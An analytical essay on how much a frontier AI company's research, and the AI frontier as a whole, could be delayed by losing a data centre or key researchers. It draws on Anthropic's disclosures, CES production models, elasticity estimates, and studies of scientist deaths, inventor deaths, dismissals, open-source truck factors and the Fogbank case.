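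Training and serving customers can share machines, as Amazon's Project Rainier shows. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the cluster, which Amazon built for Anthropic, spanned sites in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Claude was running on a million Trainium chips there. Most of them served customers, but Anthropic used some for training in the evenings. It paused those runs during the day, when demand rose, so they could survive an interruption.

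Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool, so if a site fails, it could keep its customers supplied by taking machines away from research. That would protect its revenue but delay its next model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that, about two-thirds, went on training, research and internal use. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the pool, so outsiders can't tell how much of a loss would fall on research.

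A company that lost a computing site could replace the capacity, but it would be hard. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute, and it links its present capacity to purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. A company replacing a lost site through the usual contracts might wait about as long. Companies that can pay for short-term compute can get it faster. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of it, nearly as much as its total compute bill for the previous quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links this purchase to the company's change from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. If several companies needed replacements in the same month, they would bid for the same few machines.

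### Losing a data centre

Anthropic warns investors that its other infrastructure might not be able to compensate if it lost a large facility or had a serious outage at one, Newsbeast reports in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Most of its data centres are in the United States. This exposes it to power failures there and to local bans on new sites, though it is expanding abroad, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

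The warning about a lost facility is weak evidence that such a loss is likely. It appears in the prospectus's "risk factors", which run to more than 90 pages and cover everything from human extinction to the cost of cooling computers in hotter weather. If a company's main data centre burns down and its shares fall, investors may sue, claiming that the company hid the danger, and the company has a much better defence if it warned them. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list every plausible danger, and they need not estimate how likely each one is. Blaine Townsend, an investor whom Raimonde interviewed about environmental risks, wanted companies to disclose more than "risk factors written to protect against liability".

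The warning shows that Anthropic thinks it could lose a site it can't readily replace, but not how likely that is or how long recovery would take. The contract terms are firmer evidence because they describe existing obligations.

A fire in South Korea gives some idea of how long recovery takes. On 26 September 2025, batteries caught fire at the Daejeon centre of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computers for much of the government. About 700 government systems stopped working. Officials restored many of them within weeks, partly by moving work to another centre, but the last came back only at the end of December, about three months later. Civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of working files kept on an online drive, because there was no backup outside the building.

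Frontier companies could avoid that loss by keeping copies in a second building. The drive held about 40 times as much as the training data released with K2-Horizon, and more than a thousand times as much as the weights of its largest model. After a fire, the companies would still be short of chips, and they couldn't use a checkpoint until they had somewhere to run it.

Three months is therefore only a rough guide. South Korea had to restore hundreds of different systems, many of them old, whereas an AI company might need to restart only a handful of important training runs. It could give those runs priority on its surviving machines and be training again within days. But South Korea could run most of its systems on ordinary servers, which are easy to buy. If an AI company lost its only site with enough chips close together for its largest run, that run might have to wait much longer than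 three months or continue at a smaller scale. Recovery would also be easier after a cancelled contract than after a fire, because the supplier gives Anthropic 90 days' notice to find other machines and copy its files.

### Founders, staff and control

Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Other employees receive shares that carry votes on only a few matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

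The founders' special share will not last forever. On thezvi's reading, the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so their departure would change who is in charge without leaving the company leaderless. A company's charter can transfer votes but not technical judgement or the trust that staff and suppliers place in particular people. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) counts Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks that Anthropic lists. Like the other risk factors, this is evidence that his standing matters to the company, but it does not measure how much work would stop without him.

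Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year. That average is a poor estimate of what a resignation would cost the company each year. Customers pay for models that already exist, so most of the loss would come later, and the average doesn't show which resignations would be costly.

Some employees might have to leave even if they want to stay. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic warned investors about hostile treatment by the authorities, including visa decisions that could affect its employees. A change in visa policy could force out several people at once, which is more dangerous for a small team than the same number of resignations spread over a year.

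The share sale has also changed employees' financial incentives to stay. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the co-founders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal. Other employees could sell up to 10% of theirs from the first day. Anyone who already owns shares outright can still resign and keep them. Most of the restrictions will have ended by about May 2027. Many employees will then be able to sell their shares, and some may no longer need the job. Anthropic's annual reports will give its headcount, but that figure won't show the loss of some of its most knowledgeable staff if the company hires as fast as people leave.

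## Models of research: how much delay a loss of staff would cause

Outsiders can't tell from a company's headcount how much a wave of resignations would slow its research. They need a model of how people and machines combine to produce progress. Economists have one for factories and whole economies, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and several researchers have applied it to AI:

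g = A[aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

Here g is the rate of progress, for example how fast a company's algorithms improve. L is *effective research labour*, research work weighted by how much each worker, human or AI, contributes to progress. C is the compute available for experiments. A covers whatever makes the same people and machines more productive, such as good tools and shared know-how. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters compared with compute. If L and C both start at 1 and a is 0.5, a 1% fall in labour slows progress by about 0.5%.

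The exponent r equals (s − 1)/s, where s is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as researchers. When s is high, a company short of researchers can make up for much of the loss with compute, perhaps by having software try a thousand settings that a good researcher would have narrowed down to ten. When s is close to zero, people and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxi drivers and taxis. At s = 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, but as s approaches 1 it approaches the simpler g = A × L^a × C^(1 − a).

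### Two worked examples

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose A, L and C all start at 1 and a is 0.5. Some staff leave, the company keeps all its compute, and after exactly six months it fills every empty post with someone just as good.

If labour falls by 20%, L is 0.8. At s = 1, research continues at 89.4% of its old pace, which is the square root of 0.8. At s = 0.5, r is −1 and the pace is 1/(0.5/0.8 + 0.5), or 88.9%. Either way, research slows by about 11%, and after six months the company is about 20 days behind where it would have been.

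If labour falls by 80%, the two cases differ more. At s = 1, the pace drops to 45% of normal and the delay is about 3.3 months. At s = 0.5, the pace drops to a third of normal and the delay is 4 months.

Hiring rarely goes so neatly. If replacements for the lost 20% arrived steadily over the six months, the delay would be closer to 10 days. If the posts stayed empty for six months and the new hires then took another six to become fully productive, it would be about a month. If AI systems supplied a quarter of L and their contribution stayed the same, losing a fifth of the human labour would reduce L by only 15%.

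The formula also ignores duplicated work. Two research teams may do the same work, and the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Where there is a lot of overlap, losing people slows a company less. Some models allow for this by raising research effort to a power below 1. With a power of one half, the 20% loss sets the company back about 10 days instead of 20.

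A company that keeps growing can later make up some of a delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort at the leading companies triples each year, based on growth in their staff and in the supply of chips. A year after losing staff, a company growing that fast could clear a backlog of four months' work in about 40 days, as long as each unit of effort still produced as much progress. It would also have to keep growing on schedule, which might be difficult after losing most of its researchers.

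### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate s for AI research. They wanted to know whether a flood of AI researchers could speed up progress without more computing power. This is the opposite of a staff loss, but s matters in both cases.

Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and machines for the research it wants to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, so they estimated how readily companies replace one with the other from how strongly the companies responded. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, s is 2. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

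The first version of the model gave an s of 2.58, which would make compute a good substitute for researchers. The second gave −0.10, which is impossible in this model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that compute cannot substitute for researchers at all.

The two versions differ in what they assume researchers need. The first assumes they need raw compute. As compute became cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that it could replace staff. The second assumes researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace them.

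Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They had better data for the first. If it were right, though, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly too low for compute and staff to be good substitutes.

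The data are also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources probably define research differently. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the results would not change, because the calculation depends only on changes over time. If the true ratio changed over time, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

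No later estimate has replaced these. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026, listed only Whitfill and Wu's estimate, and called it inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are two of the review's nine authors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published in October, still cites Whitfill and Wu's work on compute limits and leaves those limits to future research.

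An experiment could produce a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure what they achieve. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A company worried about resignations would learn more by asking how much progress they would make with half the researchers.

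### Labour's share of the budget

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, labour's weight, a, equals labour's share of research spending. If a dollar of salary bought more progress than a dollar of compute, the company would hire more people and rent fewer machines until both bought the same amount. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves about a third for staff. That share only approximates a, because companies can't always buy as many chips as they want.

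The table repeats the two examples for a range of elasticities and for both weights. The US manufacturing value comes from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses.

| Elasticity s | Basis | 20% loss, a = 1/2 | 80% loss, a = 1/2 | 80% loss, a = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 19 days | 2.8 months | 1.9 months |
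| 1 | Intermediate case | 19 days | 3.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 20 days | 3.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 20 days | 4.0 months | 3.4 months |
| Close to 0 | Whitfill and Wu, large experiments | 37 days | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |

For a loss of 20% of staff, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. Even for a loss of 80%, the longest delay at equal weights is less than twice the shortest. Uncertainty about the elasticity matters far more for an influx of AI researchers. At s = 0.5, an unlimited supply of them could only double the pace of progress, while at s = 1 the pace could increase without limit.

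Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to distrust estimates from ordinary industries when predicting such an influx. Two of those reasons support using the estimates for staff losses. First, the estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold increase is reckless. Losing up to half the staff stays within that range, though losing 80% does not. Second, the estimates mostly measure what happens over a year or so, before firms have had time to reorganise, and a company that has just lost its researchers has not had that time either.

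### Compute or talent

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute or of good researchers limits progress more. Much of the case for compute comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Machine learning is an experimental subject, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and the easy discoveries come first. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether companies with little compute can make up for it with better ideas. These companies often have brilliant researchers, and DeepSeek has produced several important methods. But if a method helps a company with ten times the compute just as much, the tenfold gap remains.

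Some methods may even help the richer company more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes innovations whose benefits depend on scale, which would make it hard to improve algorithms quickly without bigger training runs, but it calls the evidence shaky. Josephson's guest post for the institute, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats the central question as whether the most important improvements show their value in small models or only in large ones.

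If compute is the limit, losing researchers does little harm only when the company has more researchers than its compute can keep busy. A taxi firm with 100 drivers and 50 cars is short of cars, so it can lose 20 drivers and keep every car on the road. A firm with one driver for each car can't replace drivers with cars either, but when it loses 20 drivers, 20 cars stand idle. In the formula, a company like the first has a very small a, and a company like the second has an s close to zero. Evidence that people and compute don't replace each other therefore suggests that a staff loss would do more harm, unless the company has researchers to spare. Frontier companies probably don't think they have researchers to spare, since they spend perhaps a third of their research budgets on staff.

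The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives more weight to talent. It separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less and less as a project runs short of compute for experiments, but better taste keeps helping because the project learns more from each experiment. Forethought also expects good researchers to get around much of the compute limit by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping bad ones early.

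Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Forethought's most direct argument against compute as the limit is that progress should have slowed if it depended on those experiments, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute argument, but weaker evidence about a single leading company, which may have bought enough chips to keep running as many large experiments as before, even as the rest of the world ran fewer.

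The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If compute is scarce, each wasted experiment uses up a larger share of it, so the people who choose the experiments become more valuable. A company short of compute could lose many of its programmers with little delay but be slowed a great deal by the loss of a few research leaders.

### When a few people do much of the work

In the models so far, every researcher counts equally. Whitfill and Wu list this as a limitation of their study, because headcounts don't measure how good each researcher is.

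Suppose a company has 200 researchers, ten of whom supply 40% of the effective labour, and that a is 0.5 and replacements arrive after six months. If all researchers contributed equally, losing any ten would reduce labour by 5% and delay the company by less than five days. Losing these ten would delay it by about six weeks, whether s is 1 or 0.5. Researchers like these are also hard to find, and if replacing them took a year, the delay would double.

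The only figure on how much the best researchers matter comes from a survey that Forethought cites. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

This fits badly with the formula. At s = 1 and a = 0.5, a sixfold increase in pace with the same compute requires 36 times as much effective labour, so one top employee would have to be worth 36 median ones. At s = 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace. The guess may be too high, since eight people were imagining a company that has never existed. The formula may also be wrong to count talent as part of L. If good judgement makes everyone's experiments more informative, it raises A instead, and compute does not cushion its loss. If the ten researchers' departure reduced A by 40% and left L almost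 unchanged, progress would slow by the full 40%, and the delay after six months would be 2.4 months instead of six weeks.

That is the worst case for losing a research leader's judgement, because it assumes nobody else has any of it. Colleagues who have worked with a good leader for years have probably picked up some. The measured effects of losing scientists in other fields are a better test than any formula of how much judgement stays behind.

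### When one missing role stops the rest

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The name refers to the sealing ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well someone does it, and the scores are multiplied together, so a zero on any task makes the total zero. Ten tasks at 0.99 each produce about 90% of the possible value. If one of them drops to 0.5, the total drops to 46%, and making the other nine perfect would only raise it to 50%.

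In this model, several weak workers can't replace a strong one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* contrasts such jobs with "foolproof" ones, where two mediocre workers are as good as one excellent worker. An AI company has both kinds of job. Two average people can probably write as many routine test questions as one very good person. But when the loss jumps in the middle of a large training run, as it did repeatedly for the K2 Team, the company needs someone who can work out why, and even ten people without that skill can't make up for that person's absence.

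Suppose only two of a company's 200 researchers can diagnose such failures. Both leave, the run becomes unstable, and their colleagues need six weeks to learn the job. The run is delayed by six weeks, although the company has lost only 1% of its researchers. With all researchers treated as identical and a set to 0.5, the CES formula gives a delay of less than a day.

Stoppages like this are severe but often short, because the company can end them with a competent replacement, even a less gifted one. In the ten-task example, replacing a worker who scores 0.99 with one who scores 0.9 reduces output by only about 9%. A company can also prevent the problem at little expense by training a third person in advance, but that would do much less to replace a research leader's judgement.

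Kremer's model also suggests that departures may come in groups. Because each person's work is worth more when everyone else's is good, the most skilled workers end up together. When one of them leaves, the work of those who remain loses value, and a rival with an excellent team has more reason to hire them.

### From company delay to frontier delay

Suppose the leading company falls d months behind schedule and its nearest rival, which is unaffected, trails by k months. The frontier moves when the first of them reaches the next advance, so the frontier delay is the smaller of d and k. If several rivals follow, only the closest matters.

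Nobody knows k exactly, and this uncertainty lowers the expected delay. Suppose the leader is delayed by four months, and its rival is equally likely to be one month or seven months behind. The frontier is delayed by one month in the first case and four in the second, so the expected delay is two and a half months. If the rival were known to be four months behind, which is the average of one and seven, the delay would be four months.

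The upheaval may also change the rival's arrival date. If that date moves by e months, the frontier delay becomes the smaller of d and k + e, and e is negative when leavers join the rival. In the earlier example of an 80% loss at s = 1, the leader falls 3.3 months behind schedule. If all the leavers go to a rival of the same size, the rival has 1.8 times its old labour and the same compute, so it works 34% faster and gains two months over the same half year. If the rival had been three months behind the leader, the frontier would slip by about one month. If it had been a month and a half behind, it would reach the capability about two weeks before the leader would have, so the resignations would have sped up the frontier.

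A rival that learns from the leader's models has a positive e. If a follower is one month behind and loses half a month for each month the leader is delayed, a four-month delay at the leader sets the follower back two months. The frontier then slips by three months, instead of the one month it would slip if the leader's delay didn't affect the follower.

The value of e is also positive if the rival loses staff of its own. If 80% of the researchers at both companies left the field, each company and the frontier would be delayed by 3.3 months, however close the two companies had been.

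## Evidence from other fields: what happened when experts were lost

The formulas require a figure for how much each researcher contributes, and no AI company appears to have published one. Economists have estimated something similar in other fields by studying the colleagues of people who suddenly died or lost their posts.

Ordinary resignations are poor evidence of the effect of losing an expert, because people often leave when things are already going badly. If a group publishes less after its leader resigns, the resignation may have caused the decline, or the leader may have seen it coming. Sudden deaths, such as fatal heart attacks, largely avoid this problem because they rarely have anything to do with colleagues' publication records.

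Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the death. They find similar people who lost nobody and compare how the two groups change over the same years, a method called difference in differences. If bereaved scientists go from ten papers a year to eight while the comparison group goes from ten to nine, the death reduced their output by one paper a year each.

### Deaths of eminent scientists

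In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. All were 67 or younger and still doing research. They had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96% of these coauthors with people who had similar careers and publication records up to the time of the death, but whose own eminent coauthor had not died.

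After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often scientists cite its journal. The margin of error puts the fall between about 4% and 13%. Some of the fall is papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers also fell, by 5.3%. The decline took three to four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering.

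Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a fall of 8.2% adds up to about as much lost output as if almost four of them had stopped publishing. The coauthors' true loss is somewhat smaller, because this sum counts papers they wrote with each other more than once. The sum leaves out everything the star would have done alone.

The coauthors seem to have suffered more from losing the star's ideas than from losing the star's labor. On average, nine years had passed since their last paper with the star, so most had no joint project to disrupt. The decline was steeper, at 12.2%, for the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's. Working at the same institution made no measurable difference, and neither did the star's connections to the committees that award US research grants.

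This is the best available measure of the effect of losing a research leader's judgement. An AI company whose research slowed by 8% would fall about a month further behind schedule each year. The slowdown at a company could be larger, because these coauthors mostly ran their own laboratories and chose their own experiments, while a company's researchers may depend on a leader to choose for them.

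When a star scientist died, the field did better than the star's coauthors. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that former collaborators then published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. In the working-paper version, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which covers 452 deaths, outsiders' articles rose by 8.6% on average. The outsiders drew on different earlier work and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive.

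So a death can set back a group without setting back its field, much as an upheaval can delay one AI company without delaying the frontier. The reason would be different in AI, though. Rival companies are already competing as hard as they can, so they don't hold back until a competitor's chief scientist leaves.

### Ordinary inventors and workers

Most people who leave a company are not stars. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They had applied for only 2.5 patents each on average. The study followed 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of them and compared them with 13,350 co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died.

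Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were earning 4% less than the comparison group. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, had fallen by 15%. The losses were largest for survivors who had worked a lot with the inventor who died, and most of the decline came from inventions the two would have made together.

Jaravel and colleagues also followed people who worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent with the dead inventor, which let them rule out general disruption at the firm as the main cause. The damage was confined to a small group of collaborators, which is reassuring for a large company unless that group runs its most important project.

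They attribute most of the loss to *team-specific capital*, the skills and experience useful only within a particular partnership. It builds up over several joint projects, so a new colleague of equal ability doesn't bring it. The worked examples of delay assumed that an equally good replacement restores the company to full speed, which is too optimistic about the people who had worked closely with the person who left.

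*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examined employers' costs when a worker dies, using 33,983 deaths in German firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. The study excluded anyone with a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years, so most of the deaths were probably unexpected. It matched each worker who died with a similar worker at a similar firm where nobody died that year.

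After a worker died, colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they were more likely to stay. Over five years, the remaining staff at a firm earned about €4,241 more in total, or 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. If firms could easily hire a replacement, colleagues' pay would not have changed. Jäger and colleagues infer that experienced staff became more valuable because outsiders couldn't easily do the missing person's job.

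Jäger and colleagues use these pay rises and a model of hiring to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, or roughly €21,000 to €88,000 at the average pay in their sample. Surveys of employers had typically put the cost of hiring and training at about a month's pay. The new estimate includes losses that employers may not notice, but it depends on the model being right. The researchers had no suitable data on the firms' revenue or productivity to check it against.

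The pay rises went mostly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or a specialist died, pay in other occupations fell. That fits Kremer's O-ring model, in which everyone else's work loses value when one skilled person is missing.

### Dismissals and bombs

The deaths in these studies usually involved one person at a time. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) examines larger losses. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Some science departments lost far more than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, so the departments that lost little show how the others would have fared without the losses.

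When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output followed a bell curve across departments, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd after losing the scientists, or to about the 48th after losing the buildings. The dismissal of star scientists did much more harm, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other successful scientists.

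Nobody can train a large model without chips, whereas a mathematician can work in a borrowed room, so Waldinger's result doesn't show that people matter four times as much as compute in AI. Azoulay and colleagues were similarly cautious about extending the findings of *Superstar Extinction* to fields that rely more heavily on equipment. Waldinger's finding that losing stars does lasting damage seems more likely to apply to AI, because good AI researchers also like to work with other good researchers.

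### How to compute a truck factor

Software projects offer another kind of evidence, because their records show who wrote what. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, developed an automatic way to calculate how many people a project can't afford to lose. It starts by giving each developer a score for each file they have worked on:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

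FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, AC is the number of changes by everyone else, and ln is the natural logarithm. The weights come from earlier experiments on who knows a piece of code. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

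Suppose Ann creates a file and then changes it five times, Ben changes it ten times and Cas changes it once. Ann scores 4.4, Ben 4.3 and Cas 2.6. Ann and Ben count as authors but Cas doesn't, so the project still has someone who knows the file if one of them leaves.

The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on. It stops when fewer than half the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

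Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A third had a truck factor of one, and 65% had a truck factor of one or two. The highest was 57, for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers.

The result depends heavily on which files the program counts. Homebrew, which installs software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes from volunteers, but only 2 when it left them out. An AI company that ran the program on all its code could also get a high number, even if only two people understood the most important part.

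Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the program had identified. Developers of 30 projects agreed at least in part, and those of 27 disagreed, usually because they thought someone else would take over. When asked what would soften such a loss, 36 named documentation, more than twice as many as named any other single remedy.

### Projects that lost their main developers

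A later study tested whether someone else takes over. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16%) had at some point lost all the developers in their truck factor. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person learned enough of the code to join that group.

A single new developer took over in 86% of the recoveries, and in 64% the new main developers arrived within a year. About half the projects were rescued entirely by people who had already made smaller contributions. Most of the rescuers who answered a survey had been using the software and wanted it to keep working. Several had trouble getting permission to change the code, because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

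In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much smaller. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. The difference between 16% and 90% is partly due to the choice of projects and probably partly due to the definitions. In the earlier study, a developer counted as having left only if someone else was still changing the code at least a year later, so a project that everyone dropped at once didn't count as having lost its developers. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone inactive for a year as having left.

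Neither study can show that the departures caused the failures. Developers often abandon software because it is finished or because nobody wants it. Unlike the death studies, these two have no comparison group of similar projects whose developers stayed, so their recovery rates are better evidence about how a takeover happens than about how much harm a departure does.

### Lost know-how in nuclear weapons

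In all these fields, other people kept doing similar work. Nuclear weapons design raises the question of what happens when nearly everyone who knows how to do something stops doing it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers had equations, computer programs and test results on file, but they also relied on tacit knowledge, such as when to trust a program's predictions or whether a modified design was close enough to one that had worked. New designers learned this from older ones and by taking part in nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, this knowledge would be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of the technology.

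They also pointed to the early history of the atomic bomb. The United States took about three years to build one. The Soviet Union took four, although a spy had supplied a detailed description of the American design, and Britain took nearly six, although British scientists had worked on the American project. These dates are only weak evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge. The later programmes should have been faster if written knowledge were enough, but they also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however good the instructions are.

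Fogbank is a more direct case. It is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads but found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in March 2009 that this knowledge was lost because officials had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

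According to the auditors, the problem added $69 million to the cost and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year. They also criticised the agency's management, which had foreseen the risk and planned for it but had not carried out the plan properly. The delay was therefore due to poor management as well as lost knowledge.

Better records might not have been enough either. In its own account, Los Alamos National Laboratory traced the difficulty to an impurity in one ingredient. The old process had left the impurity in, but a modern cleaning step removed it. The impurity was essential to the finished material, but the original workers didn't know that, so they couldn't have written it down.

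### Do these results apply to AI companies?

The most obvious difference is company size. One death at the average German firm in Jäger and colleagues' study removed about 7% of the staff, while one resignation from Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, removes about 0.02%. The average departure must therefore matter far less to a frontier company.

But a project with many contributors can still depend on a few of them. Sprockets, a tool for building websites, had 61 contributors when Avelino and colleagues studied it, and two of them had made 95% of the changes. Jaravel and colleagues' results suggest that losing one of two such people would mainly harm the other, wherever they worked. At an AI company, the relevant team may be no larger than the staff of a German bakery, because it may be only the handful of people who keep one training run going.

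AI companies have a much better record of their work than the makers of Fogbank did, because a training run is software and a saved copy preserves even the steps nobody thought to write down. If a model's success depended on an accidental quirk in the data, running the same code on the same data would reproduce the quirk. By contrast, the Fogbank process lost an impurity it depended on when someone cleaned an ingredient more thoroughly.

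This protection weakens when a company changes its chips, data or model size, as it often does between models, because the code doesn't show which parts of the old recipe mattered.

AI companies can also hire replacements, whereas most open-source projects had to wait for a volunteer. A developer of IPython, a tool for scientific programming, told Avelino and colleagues that if its four main people left, "the project would hire some more people". Even the top of Jäger and colleagues' range, nearly three years' salary, is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute.

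But money doesn't help a company replace staff if there is no one qualified to hire. Jäger and colleagues found higher replacement costs where the local labour market had few people in the dead worker's occupation. Few people have carried out a frontier training run, and most of them already work for one of the leading companies. A company that hires one of them shortens its own delay but creates a vacancy at a rival. If both companies have lost staff, they may spend a lot of money hiring the same few people from each other.

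The older studies are a poor guide to how long such effects would take in AI, because the field changes so quickly. The decline reported in *Superstar Extinction* took years to appear, probably because scientists could still use the star's last ideas for a while and because medical research grants run for three to five years. AI companies work in cycles of months, so they would probably see a similar decline sooner.

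AI companies may also recover sooner from losing experts, because many algorithmic insights soon become outdated. One developer in Avelino and colleagues' survey said that once code is old enough, even its original author has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes". The ability to choose good experiments probably stays useful longer. Scientists whose coauthors died seem to have missed this ability, so the effects of losing a research leader could still last for years.

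A coordinated exit is the hardest case to judge from this evidence, because a single death leaves behind the colleagues who know most about that person's work, while a group resignation may take them too. Suppose three engineers know how to keep training stable on a new type of chip. If they leave one at a time over several years, the other two can train a successor each time, and the company may hardly notice. But if all three leave on the same day, nobody is left to train their successors, so adding up the effects of three separate deaths would badly underestimate the harm.

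Open-source projects that lost every main developer are an imperfect test of this, because the developers often left gradually. The Point Cloud Library, software for processing three-dimensional scans, had six main developers. Five made their last contribution before May 2014, and the sixth stayed until June 2015. Others had a year to learn from the sixth, but contributions still fell sharply afterwards.

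The dismissals Waldinger studied are a closer comparison, because a department could lose several scientists within a short time, and the damage lasted. However, the policy that removed those scientists also excluded many of their potential replacements. An AI company that lost a tenth of its researchers could recruit worldwide, unless the reason they left also deterred the people it wanted to hire.

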